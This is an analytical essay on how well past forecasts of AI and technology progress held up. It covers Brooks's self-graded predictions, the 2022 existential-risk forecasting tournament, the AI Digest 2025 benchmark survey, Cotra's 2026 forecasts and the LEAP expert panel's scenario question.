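| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | NET 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Right |
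| A robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task | Right |
| A robot carries packages from a van into a house | NET 2028 | No plausible demonstration | Right |
| Regular paid flights into orbit | NET 2027 | None by the main provider in 2026 | Right |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | BY 2026 | Both companies had paused their flights | Wrong |

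All six NET predictions were right and the only BY prediction was wrong. Someone who expected none of these things ever to happen would have got the same six right. Brooks first calls both spaceflight predictions correct, but later concedes that he was too optimistic about the suborbital flights.

He still did much better than the people he was arguing with. He keeps a chart of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that industry executives made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true. Published sales figures also clearly confirm his forecast for electric cars. Early in 2023 he worried that it was too pessimistic, since at the growth rate of the time electric cars would have reached 28% of sales in 2025.

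Scoring the AI predictions relies more on his judgement. In 2018 he expected a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as that thing. They were big, but they are a form of deep learning, as his own explanation of how they work shows, so a strict grader would leave the prediction open until the end of 2027. He also counts it as settled that researchers and the press have moved beyond the Turing test, although Jones and Bergen's study of the test made news in 2025.

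He may sometimes grade himself too harshly. He had expected that in 2025 companies would release a conversational agent that keeps long-term context and doesn't fall into repeated patterns. He marked this as too optimistic because language models have no proper lasting memory. But by then several chatbots could recall earlier conversations with a user, and a lenient grader might have counted the prediction as correct.

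### Has a driverless taxi service arrived?

Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. By January 2025, Waymo, a sister company of Google, had a service in San Francisco that he said "looks and feels like this", eight years early. Brooks (2025) added a new category, "hemming and hawing", instead of marking the prediction wrong. The category is for things that look like what he had predicted but aren't what the companies had promised.

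He objects that Waymo's cars call on remote staff when they get stuck. The staff don't steer or brake, but they may tell a car to move into the next lane and go around a parked truck. Whether the prediction is judged correct depends on whether this kind of help is allowed.

| What "driverless" requires | Does Waymo in San Francisco qualify? | "Not before 2032" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody at the wheel | Yes | Wrong |
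| Also nobody steering or braking remotely | Yes, by Brooks's description | Wrong |
| Also nobody advising the car remotely | No | Still standing |
| Also a sustainable business | Not yet shown | Still standing |

Brooks's earlier writing partly supports the two strict readings. He said in the 2018 post that his milestones are about viable businesses, not demonstrations, and in a 2019 comment he excluded anyone "operating" the car remotely. It is debatable whether giving advice counts as operating.

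Brooks didn't apply the strict reading consistently. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, he described his 2022 rides with Cruise, a rival of Waymo, as "truly driverless". In October 2023, in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part II*, he still called Cruise's service a driverless taxi. Three months later he ruled that it was not driverless, because Cruise had admitted that its staff intervened a few percent of the time. That change was a reasonable response to new information. But in July 2026 he relaxed the definition to allow remote help for the prediction about 50 cities, and left the 2032 prediction open. The looser definition couldn't have refuted the first prediction, since Waymo was nowhere near 50 cities, but it might have refuted the 2032 one.

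The difference between the definitions matters in practice. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests for staff to confirm what to do at some of the dark traffic lights. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Paying remote staff also reduces the savings from having no driver. Nobody outside the company knows how much help the cars need. Brooks cites reports of an intervention every one to two miles. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one reader had heard from friends that the cars went over 100 miles between interventions, and complained that Brooks's standard was so ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it.

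Brooks has a better argument based on the words "arbitrary pick and drop off". On his two dozen rides in 2025, Waymo chose where to pick him up and rarely dropped him at his door. Human taxi drivers usually pick up and drop off passengers where they ask. A grader who takes "arbitrary" literally can count the prediction as correct without settling the dispute over remote staff.

The same question affects Alexander's list. In February 2023, he counted his 80% claim about hailing a self-driving car as true. By then, California had granted Cruise what the company called the first "Driverless Deployment Permit", and driverless taxis were also running in Phoenix, according to EarthSky (2022). Under Brooks's strict definition, the claim would be false and Alexander's Brier score would rise from 0.141 to 0.151, even if the two men agreed on the facts.

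### Grading one's own list

Alexander and Brooks both made it harder for themselves to cheat. Alexander set the date and the numbers in advance, and Brooks leaves his original post online unedited. Both also openly report their failures. But a forecaster who grades his own claims remembers what he meant, and can easily grade that instead of what he wrote.

Forecasters can also leave claims out when they score a list. Alexander gave no verdict on a 70% claim about US intervention in a Middle Eastern war. *Five More Years*, a reader's review on the forum The Motte, quotes another claim he left out, an 80% chance that he would miss the most important trend of the period. He admits to missing the war in Ukraine, so he could plausibly have counted that claim as a hit, and the omission was hardly self-serving. In his yearly lists he throws out claims he can't decide. This is a greater risk to the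 score, because unclear cases often include predicted events that only partly happened.

Forecasters leave other claims off their lists. At the end of 2017, with Bitcoin above $12,000, Brooks almost predicted when it would fall to $200. He sensibly left this out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies, so his record is evidence about his judgement in fields he knows, not about his hunches in general.

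Readers also introduce selection when they decide whose list to remember. Suppose 1,000 people each make 20 independent predictions with 80% confidence, but each prediction has only a 50% chance of being right. About six people will get 16 or more right by luck. If journalists write about only those six, each will seem to have an excellent, well-calibrated record. To avoid this, the forecasters have to be chosen before the results are in, and all of their grades published.

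For a single list, the forecaster can publish every claim with a probability and a source, and name an outside grader with no stake in the result. Two graders working separately would be better, because any claim they disagree on is probably badly worded. Another reader, on Hacker News, suggested that forecasters who want a credible scorecard put their predictions on a third-party platform such as Metaculus. Brooks would then have had to say in 2018 whether remote advice was allowed.

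Alexander thought his results were neither particularly great nor bad, and said he might have a stronger opinion if more people had tried the exercise. If 50 people had put probabilities on his claims, a surprise such as faster AI progress would have affected all their scores. Readers could then have compared the forecasters with each other, which would have removed much of the effect of shared luck.

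## Forecasts of benchmark scores: the 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people answered the same forecasting questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts. Two years later, AI Digest surveyed 421 people about how far AI would advance by the end of 2025. Both asked for forecasts of benchmark scores, which a grader can settle by looking up a published number. The 2022 forecasters greatly underestimated AI progress, while those in the later survey came close on most benchmarks.

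### How the tournament worked

Participants first made their forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate groups. After that, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone debated and forecast again, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). In a recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

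The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. Participants cannot wait until 2100 to be paid for questions about that year, so the institute also tried paying bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts, as its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains.

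Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting each other's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested it on questions with known answers. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group that expected neither kind of score. A weakness of the method is that a forecaster who thinks everyone else is making the same mistake scores better by repeating it than by correcting it.

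### What the forecasters expected of AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of the outcomes were about AI abilities. Three were scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). The fourth was a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to these outcomes.

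| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the IMO | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These are presumably the chances of a result at least as high, or as early, as the real one. Over many quantities, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50%, because results would land above her median as often as below it. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance that a calibrated forecaster would average *a* or less, for *a* up to 25%, is

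$$\frac{(4a)^4}{24}$$

This gives about 0.1% for the superforecasters' average and 4% for the experts'. But the outcomes weren't independent, since all four depended on how quickly language models improved. If they had been perfectly correlated, the chances would be about 10% and 25%. The real values lie in between, so the superforecasters were probably biased against expecting fast progress, and the experts may have been too.

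The forecasts may have been low partly because the participants expected slow growth in the causes of AI progress. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their views with estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The superforecasters expected spending on training AI models to grow by 6 to 11% a year and the experts by 6 to 20%, while Epoch's range was 34 to 91%. Over three years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 1.4, and growth of 34% a year multiplies it by 2.4. The superforecasters also expected algorithms to improve more slowly than Epoch did. Forecasters who start from such figures will expect modest benchmark scores even if their reasoning is sound.

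By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. So their better AI forecasts aren't clear evidence that they understood AI better. They may have been more optimistic about technology in general, although the AI experts and climate experts were mostly different people.

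### Simple rules and group medians

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters did about as well as experts did in their own fields. The typical participant did far better than the educated members of the public whom the institute surveyed. But individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend.

The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. If a rare event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 5% chance scores slightly worse than a rule that gave it none. The no-change rule must have done very badly on the AI outcomes, because it predicts that scores stay at their 2022 levels. The institute's overall result doesn't show whether continuing the trend would have beaten people on the AI questions alone.

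The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation. An invented example shows when a median helps. The true score is 65 in both rows.

| Three forecasts | Average error of the individuals | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|
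| 40, 60, 90 | 18 | 5 |
| 20, 30, 40 | 35 | 35 |

In the first row, some forecasts are too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel. In the second, all the forecasts are too low, and the median is no better than the average individual. The AI questions of 2022 were closer to the second case, since both groups' forecasts were mostly too low.

### Whether short-run accuracy shows whom to trust about 2100

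The median expert in the tournament gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Months of argument hardly changed this. The organisers had hoped that accuracy on early questions would help show which group to believe, but accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. If two people expect the same things by 2025, what happens by then won't show which of them is right about 2100. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a later study that points the same way in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. One group of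 participants gave AI a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the other gave it 0.1%. The researchers looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers might bring the two groups closer. The best one was expected to narrow the gap by about one percentage point.

The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Relying on one person's judgment avoids a long argument over the meaning of AGI, but it makes the forecast partly about Bostrom's opinions.

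### The 2025 survey

AI Digest recruited its forecasters through its newsletter and the social network X, so they were a very different group. Nearly three-quarters reported some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040.

The survey's aggregate forecast is the median of the respondents' median forecasts. The table uses the results in Epoch AI's analysis. RE-Bench consists of open problems in machine learning, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong human solution gets 1. Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity contests, OSWorld tests simple work on a computer, and FrontierMath contains extremely hard mathematics problems. The last column works like the pace multiplier for *AI 2027*.

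| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Actual rise ÷ predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.27 |
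| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.11 |

The starting values for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath are scores of o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024, while the survey was open. Revenue is annualized by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve.

Epoch judged that the medians were basically right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and fairly close on SWE-bench and OSWorld. Its verdict on OSWorld was a little generous, because Epoch wrote it when the result stood at 66.3%, and a later correction to 72.6% doubled the error to almost 13 points. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasters were predicting scores on a version of the test that didn't exist yet.

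The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly due to chance. People who answered before o3 was announced, when the best score was about 2%, had a median about 30% below the final result. Those who answered afterward were about 10% too high. The combined median was almost exactly right because these errors offset each other. The starting value of 24% is also debatable, because it came from OpenAI's own test. In Epoch's testing, which also supplied the final result, o3's best score was nearer 19%.

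The result for RE-Bench comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have scored higher. Some respondents had forecast scores above 1.82, which is roughly the highest possible average over all seven. They would have noticed this limit if they had looked up the maximum score for each task.

About a third of respondents also gave 80% ranges. These contained the result 81% of the time on average for the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue. The 81% figure is weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks, because everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same result, so a single surprise can make hundreds of ranges wrong.

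### Why forecasters missed on Cybench

Epoch looked for an explanation in the reasons that a few dozen respondents wrote down. Some mainly argued that the tasks were hard and didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. Difficulty alone isn't enough to forecast a score, because a benchmark that is hard for today's models can still be solved within a year if scores are rising quickly.

Other respondents thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores. A model that does well on Cybench may also be good at attacking real computer systems, and announcing this invites scrutiny. It was reasonable to consider this, since the question was about the best published score, but these respondents overestimated the companies' reluctance. The final score of 82% came from Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks it attempted. The median forecast was equivalent to solving about 24.

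On SWE-bench, respondents erred in the other direction, forecasting 88% when scores stopped near 81%. They reasoned, correctly, that companies train their models hard for this benchmark and like to advertise the results. Epoch found no clear reason why scores stopped there, and it could only guess at why the Cybench forecast missed. The few dozen people who explained their forecasts may not be typical of the 345 who answered.

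The survey also included four questions on whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents had doubted that a model could meaningfully help a beginner with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time. The fourth question, on persuasion, became void when OpenAI dropped the category.

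### Revenue and public concern

The forecast for revenue was too low by a factor of 1.9. Part of the error was in the survey itself, because its starting figure of $4.7 billion included a number for OpenAI from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Suppose that respondents took the starting figure and multiplied it by the growth they expected. The error then splits into two parts:

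$$\frac{30.4}{16}=\underbrace{\frac{6.4}{4.7}}_{\text{old starting figure}}\times\underbrace{\frac{30.4/6.4}{16/4.7}}_{\text{growth}}\approx 1.36\times 1.40$$

About half of the forecast error came from an incorrect starting figure and half from underestimating growth. With the correct figure, respondents would have forecast about $22 billion. Many extrapolated two- or threefold annual growth, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

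For public concern, the no-change rule's forecast of 0.45% would have missed the result by less than 0.2 points, while the median forecast missed it by about 1.4. Epoch suspects that people simply picked a small round number such as 1% or 2%. The medians beat the no-change rule on the other six quantities in the table.

### What can be scored for 2026

AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January, but its questions are about the end of the year. For now, the most useful check on one-year forecasts comes from Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey. In January 2026, she published forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her medians were 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report and $110 billion for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December.

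By early March Cotra thought the time-horizon forecast was clearly too low. It may still be impossible to settle, because 24 hours is beyond what METR can reliably measure with its current tasks. She describes the revenue forecast of $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times the previous December's $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would have given about $150 billion. Both figures fall within her range, which runs from $60 billion at the 20th percentile to $300 billion at the 80th.

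Cotra also listed ten tasks, five easier and five harder. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. She assessed all ten in August in *Hurtling through 2026*, on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Field | Easier task (80%) | By 13 August | Harder task (20%) | By 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
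| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a story game as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO | Done | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Disputed |

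Cotra calls a prediction "falsified" when AI has done the task, even if she gave AI an 80% chance of doing it. If nothing changed by December, her Brier score would be between 0.10 and 0.22, depending on how the unclear cases are resolved. A calibrated forecaster with the same probabilities would expect a score of 0.16.

The dispute over the mathematics paper is about whether proving new results was enough. Cotra had forecast that an AI would write a publishable paper. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, with proofs that software had checked, but several people told her that AI couldn't yet explain its results well enough. She considered the task done "in spirit" because she had mainly been thinking about the mathematics, though it was still open under the original wording.

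Two AI models, Fable and Sol, did much of the grading. Fable rated it likely that an AI had organised a birthday party somewhere without anyone documenting it, while Sol rated it unlikely. Fable also accepted the four-minute film at first, but when Cotra asked the models for the best examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

Cotra felt that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. The count of finished tasks doesn't clearly support this. If each of the 80% tasks had the same chance of falling in every month from mid-January, the chance that AI had done it by 13 August was

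$$1-0.2^{7/11.5}\approx 62\%$$

That is about three of the five, and for the harder tasks the same method gives 0.6 of the five. Both are close to what happened. AI would be ahead of schedule if Cotra had expected most of the progress late in the year, which is plausible because the technology keeps improving. She could have avoided the ambiguity by also giving a probability for the middle of the year.

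### Why the 2025 forecasts did better

Forecasters in the 2025 survey had a much shorter wait for results than those in 2022, who were forecasting up to almost three years ahead, long enough for new models and methods to add up. On FrontierMath, one announcement was enough to move the typical forecast from well below the result to slightly above it. The effect also shows in the rankings, where Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall but eighth among the 138 people who had answered before o3, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The longer wait can explain why the 2022 medians were further off, but it should also have made forecasters less certain, so it can't explain why superforecasters gave the actual results an average chance of only 9.7%.

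Who took part may also matter. The 2025 respondents mostly followed AI closely and expected it to advance quickly, and in 2022 the experts' forecasts were closer than the superforecasters' to the actual results. Within the 2025 survey, though, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored no better than those who expected it later. This doesn't rule out an effect of who took part, because even most of the later group expected it by 2040, and the survey had very few real sceptics for comparison.

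By December 2024, forecasters had also seen two years of rapid progress since ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament ended. They could do well on benchmarks by expecting that progress to continue. The Cybench miss fits this explanation, since some of the people whose forecasts were too low hadn't extrapolated. The revenue forecasts fit it less well, because many people did extrapolate but growth sped up.

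All three changed between the two exercises, as did the benchmarks, so their separate effects can't be determined from the results. Luck could also have affected the results. Models that do well on one of the five benchmarks tend to do well on the others, and if the correlation between the forecasters' errors were 0.5, five benchmarks would provide less evidence than two independent ones. A fairer test would be to ask superforecasters and AI specialists the same questions, both one and three years ahead, and record a simple trend forecast alongside their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel that can do part of this, because it questions the same people repeatedly.

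## The LEAP expert panel: forecasts for 2030 and a question misread as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and surveys it about once a month, mostly asking for forecasts for dates between 2026 and 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported results from the first three survey waves that November. The 339 experts were 119 people working on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

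### What the experts expect by 2030

| Quantity | Recent level | Median expert's forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US electricity that AI uses | 1% | 7% |
| Share of US work hours in which people use generative AI | 4.1% | 18% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% |
| US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles | 0.27% | 20% |
| Private investment in AI worldwide, per year | $130 billion | $260 billion |

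Members of the public expected slower change on most questions. Their median was 10% for work hours and 12% for ride-hailing trips. The four groups of experts hardly differed, so economists weren't noticeably more sceptical than people in the AI industry.

The experts disagreed widely. A quarter thought most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, while another quarter expected less than 10%. Many were also unsure of their own answers. On work hours, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the figure would be below 9%. Across all questions that allowed a range, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation to disagreement between forecasters and 49% to each forecaster's own uncertainty.

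The figure for work hours will be hard to measure. Its recent level comes from a working paper by Bick and colleagues. The paper's newer version gives a range of 1.6 to 6.6%, and LEAP uses the midpoint, 4.1%. If estimates in 2030 are uncertain by the same proportion, an estimate centred on 18% will run from 7 to 29%, and a grader will need a rule for choosing a number from that range.

Panelists had also seen an older starting figure of 2%. Their forecast of 18% is nine times that figure but 4.4 times the newer one. If they thought in multiples, they would have forecast about 37% from the correct starting figure. AI Digest's revenue question had the same problem.

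The companionship forecast is about adults who say in a survey that they use AI at least once a day for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or a simulated relationship. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bad day at work might call this emotional support or just asking for advice. A pollster who asked only about "AI companions" would probably find fewer such people, so the 2030 result will depend partly on whether the wording stays the same.

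### Early results

The experts' forecasts were too low for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert predicted a best score on its "Hard" section of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, as forecasters did in its 2022 tournament.

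However, a reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 hard problems. When the institute asked the question, four models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems. GPT-5.2 later solved five. The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so the experts were about three problems too low. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would still solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. The question also seems to count the best score by any model on any set, which makes a lucky high score more likely. The experts were probably too cautious, but by less than it appears from the percentages.

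Another early check uses METR's 80% time horizon, for which the record was 1.5 hours when the panel's eighth wave began on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, Claude Mythos Preview raised the record to 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's forecast and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

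The panel's longer-term forecast looks even more cautious. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters' median was 2028. Getting from 3.1 to 8 hours takes about 1.4 doublings. If the experts meant the end of 2030, that allows around 40 months for each doubling, although METR's May update alone had more than doubled the record.

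LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can also show how they change their minds. In spring 2026, it repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups shrank by about half, and because these averages cover the same people, a change in who took part can't explain it.

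### How a vote share became a probability

One question in the first wave described three possible levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator that can do almost any five-day freelance programming job. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

Experts estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. But Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world closest to the rapid scenario. They used this number to support one of their main findings, that experts expect much slower progress than AI company leaders do.

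The share of people who will vote for something is different from the chance that it will happen, or even that it will win the vote. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 95% sure that the candidate will win.

Two hypothetical forecasters show how large the difference can be. Anna thinks progress probably won't be rapid, but that nearly everyone will recognise rapid progress if it happens. Ben thinks progress probably will be rapid, but that most panelists will be slow to admit it.

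| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 25% | 80% |
| Panelists who choose "rapid" if it is | 90% | 35% |
| Panelists who choose "rapid" if it isn't | 10% | 10% |
| Expected share who choose "rapid" | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that more than half choose "rapid" | 25% | 0% |

Let *p* be the chance of rapid progress, *r* the share who would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and *w* the share who would choose it wrongly. The expected share *s* is

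$$s=p\,r+(1-p)\,w$$

This is 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.30 for Anna and 0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.30 for Ben, so a reader who sees only the 30% can't tell them apart.

Solving for the probability gives

$$p=\frac{s-w}{r-w}$$

If *s* is 23% and the panel is certain to judge correctly, *p* is also 23%. If 90% of the panel would recognise rapid progress (*r*) and 20% would see it where there was none (*w*), *p* is only about 4%. If those figures were 60% and 5%, *p* would be 33%. The survey didn't ask for *r* or *w*, so nobody can calculate *p* from the real panelists' answers.

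The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. The institute uses squared error, so Anna and Ben should both answer 30%, the average of the results they expect. If the penalty were the plain distance from the result, each should give the median instead, 10% for Anna and 35% for Ben. Many panelists may not have worked out what the squared-error rule implied for their answers.

### The critics, the defence and the correction

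Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the error soon after the report came out. Another user, titotal, worked through the mathematics and discussed it with the institute. They found three versions of the question. Survey respondents were asked for a share of votes, a footnote in the report described the chance that panelists would choose a scenario, and the main text gave the chance that the scenario would best match reality.

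titotal thought that if the researchers could misread the question as asking for a probability, many panelists probably had too. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of them describing the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Correcting the report can't fix this, because nobody knows which question each panelist was answering.

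Bouchard had also pointed out that a scenario can be the "best match" without fully coming true. If a forecaster gives a 23% chance that the world will be closer to the rapid scenario than to the other two, that figure includes worlds where AI falls well short of the rapid description, so the chance that everything in it comes true must be lower. Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, accepted this criticism and promised to add the qualification.

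The institute asked about the panel's votes because researchers can count them. A forecaster's direct probability for "rapid" would be hard to score, since people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger gave the example of Bob, a stubborn man who will call AI progress rapid whatever happens. If researchers ask Bob how his colleagues will vote, they can check his forecast and reward him for accuracy.

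Bob's answer still combines his view of AI with his view of his colleagues. titotal proposed asking about the two separately. Karger's more convincing reply was that the error had little effect on the report's findings, since several pieces of evidence supported each one.

Later surveys partly test this reply, because they asked for probabilities directly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a separate group of economists, among others, on the same kind of scenarios. In February 2026, the institute also gave LEAP a shortened version of that survey.

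| Who answered | What they estimated | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, first wave, average | Share of the panel | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Economists in the separate survey, average | Probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| LEAP experts, February 2026, median | Probability | 24% | 50% | 20% |

The last row doesn't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. It is close to the first row, which suggests that the original report wasn't far from what the panel believed. Perhaps many panelists had given their own probabilities in the first wave. The comparison isn't exact, since months had passed and only 231 experts answered in February. Karger seems to have been right that the error didn't change the main picture, but the institute couldn't have known this from the first survey alone.

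By early December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected the report and its announcement. Both now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute has also been more careful with the words "best match". *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, its summary of the economists' survey, gives 47% as the chance that the moderate scenario would "most closely match" the world in 2030.

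Another dispute followed over the institute's short blog post summarizing a later wave. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the pool of superforecasters, wrote in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the post gave a very different impression from the full report.

### No option below "slow"

Bouchard's main objection was to the scenarios themselves, and it would apply even if the institute had asked for probabilities. Respondents who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes had no option to choose. In that scenario, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can also write a three-minute song as good as one from a major record label, and plan and book a family's week-long holiday. Household robots can make coffee and load the dishwasher in some modern homes, though slowly and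 with occasional help.

Bouchard put the chance of such abilities by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. Murphy replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Murphy and colleagues describe that scenario as a world where progress levels off "at close-to-current levels", which hardly fits the household robots it includes. The median Metaculus forecast for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032, although that question sets stricter conditions than the slow scenario.

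For programming, Bouchard's estimate looks much too low. METR's 50% horizon of at least 16 hours suggests that, by spring 2026, AI could already do half of eight-hour software tasks as tidy as METR's. The robots may well take longer. A panelist in 2030 could therefore find AI at the rapid level in programming and below the slow level in housework, and the question gives no weights for combining the two.

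Murphy's defence was that panelists only had to choose the nearest match. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, the slow scenario would still be the closest of the three, so the options cover every possible future. The instructions also mention that progress may be slow in some areas and fast in others. Each extra scenario makes a long question longer, which can lead to careless answers.

This defence works for settling the question but not for interpreting the answers. A forecaster who expects AI to stagnate and one who expects dishwasher robots would both choose "slow". If the institute reported that 28% expected slow progress, readers couldn't tell how many of that 28% expected almost none. A fourth option, "less progress than in the slow scenario", would add only one line and separate the two groups.

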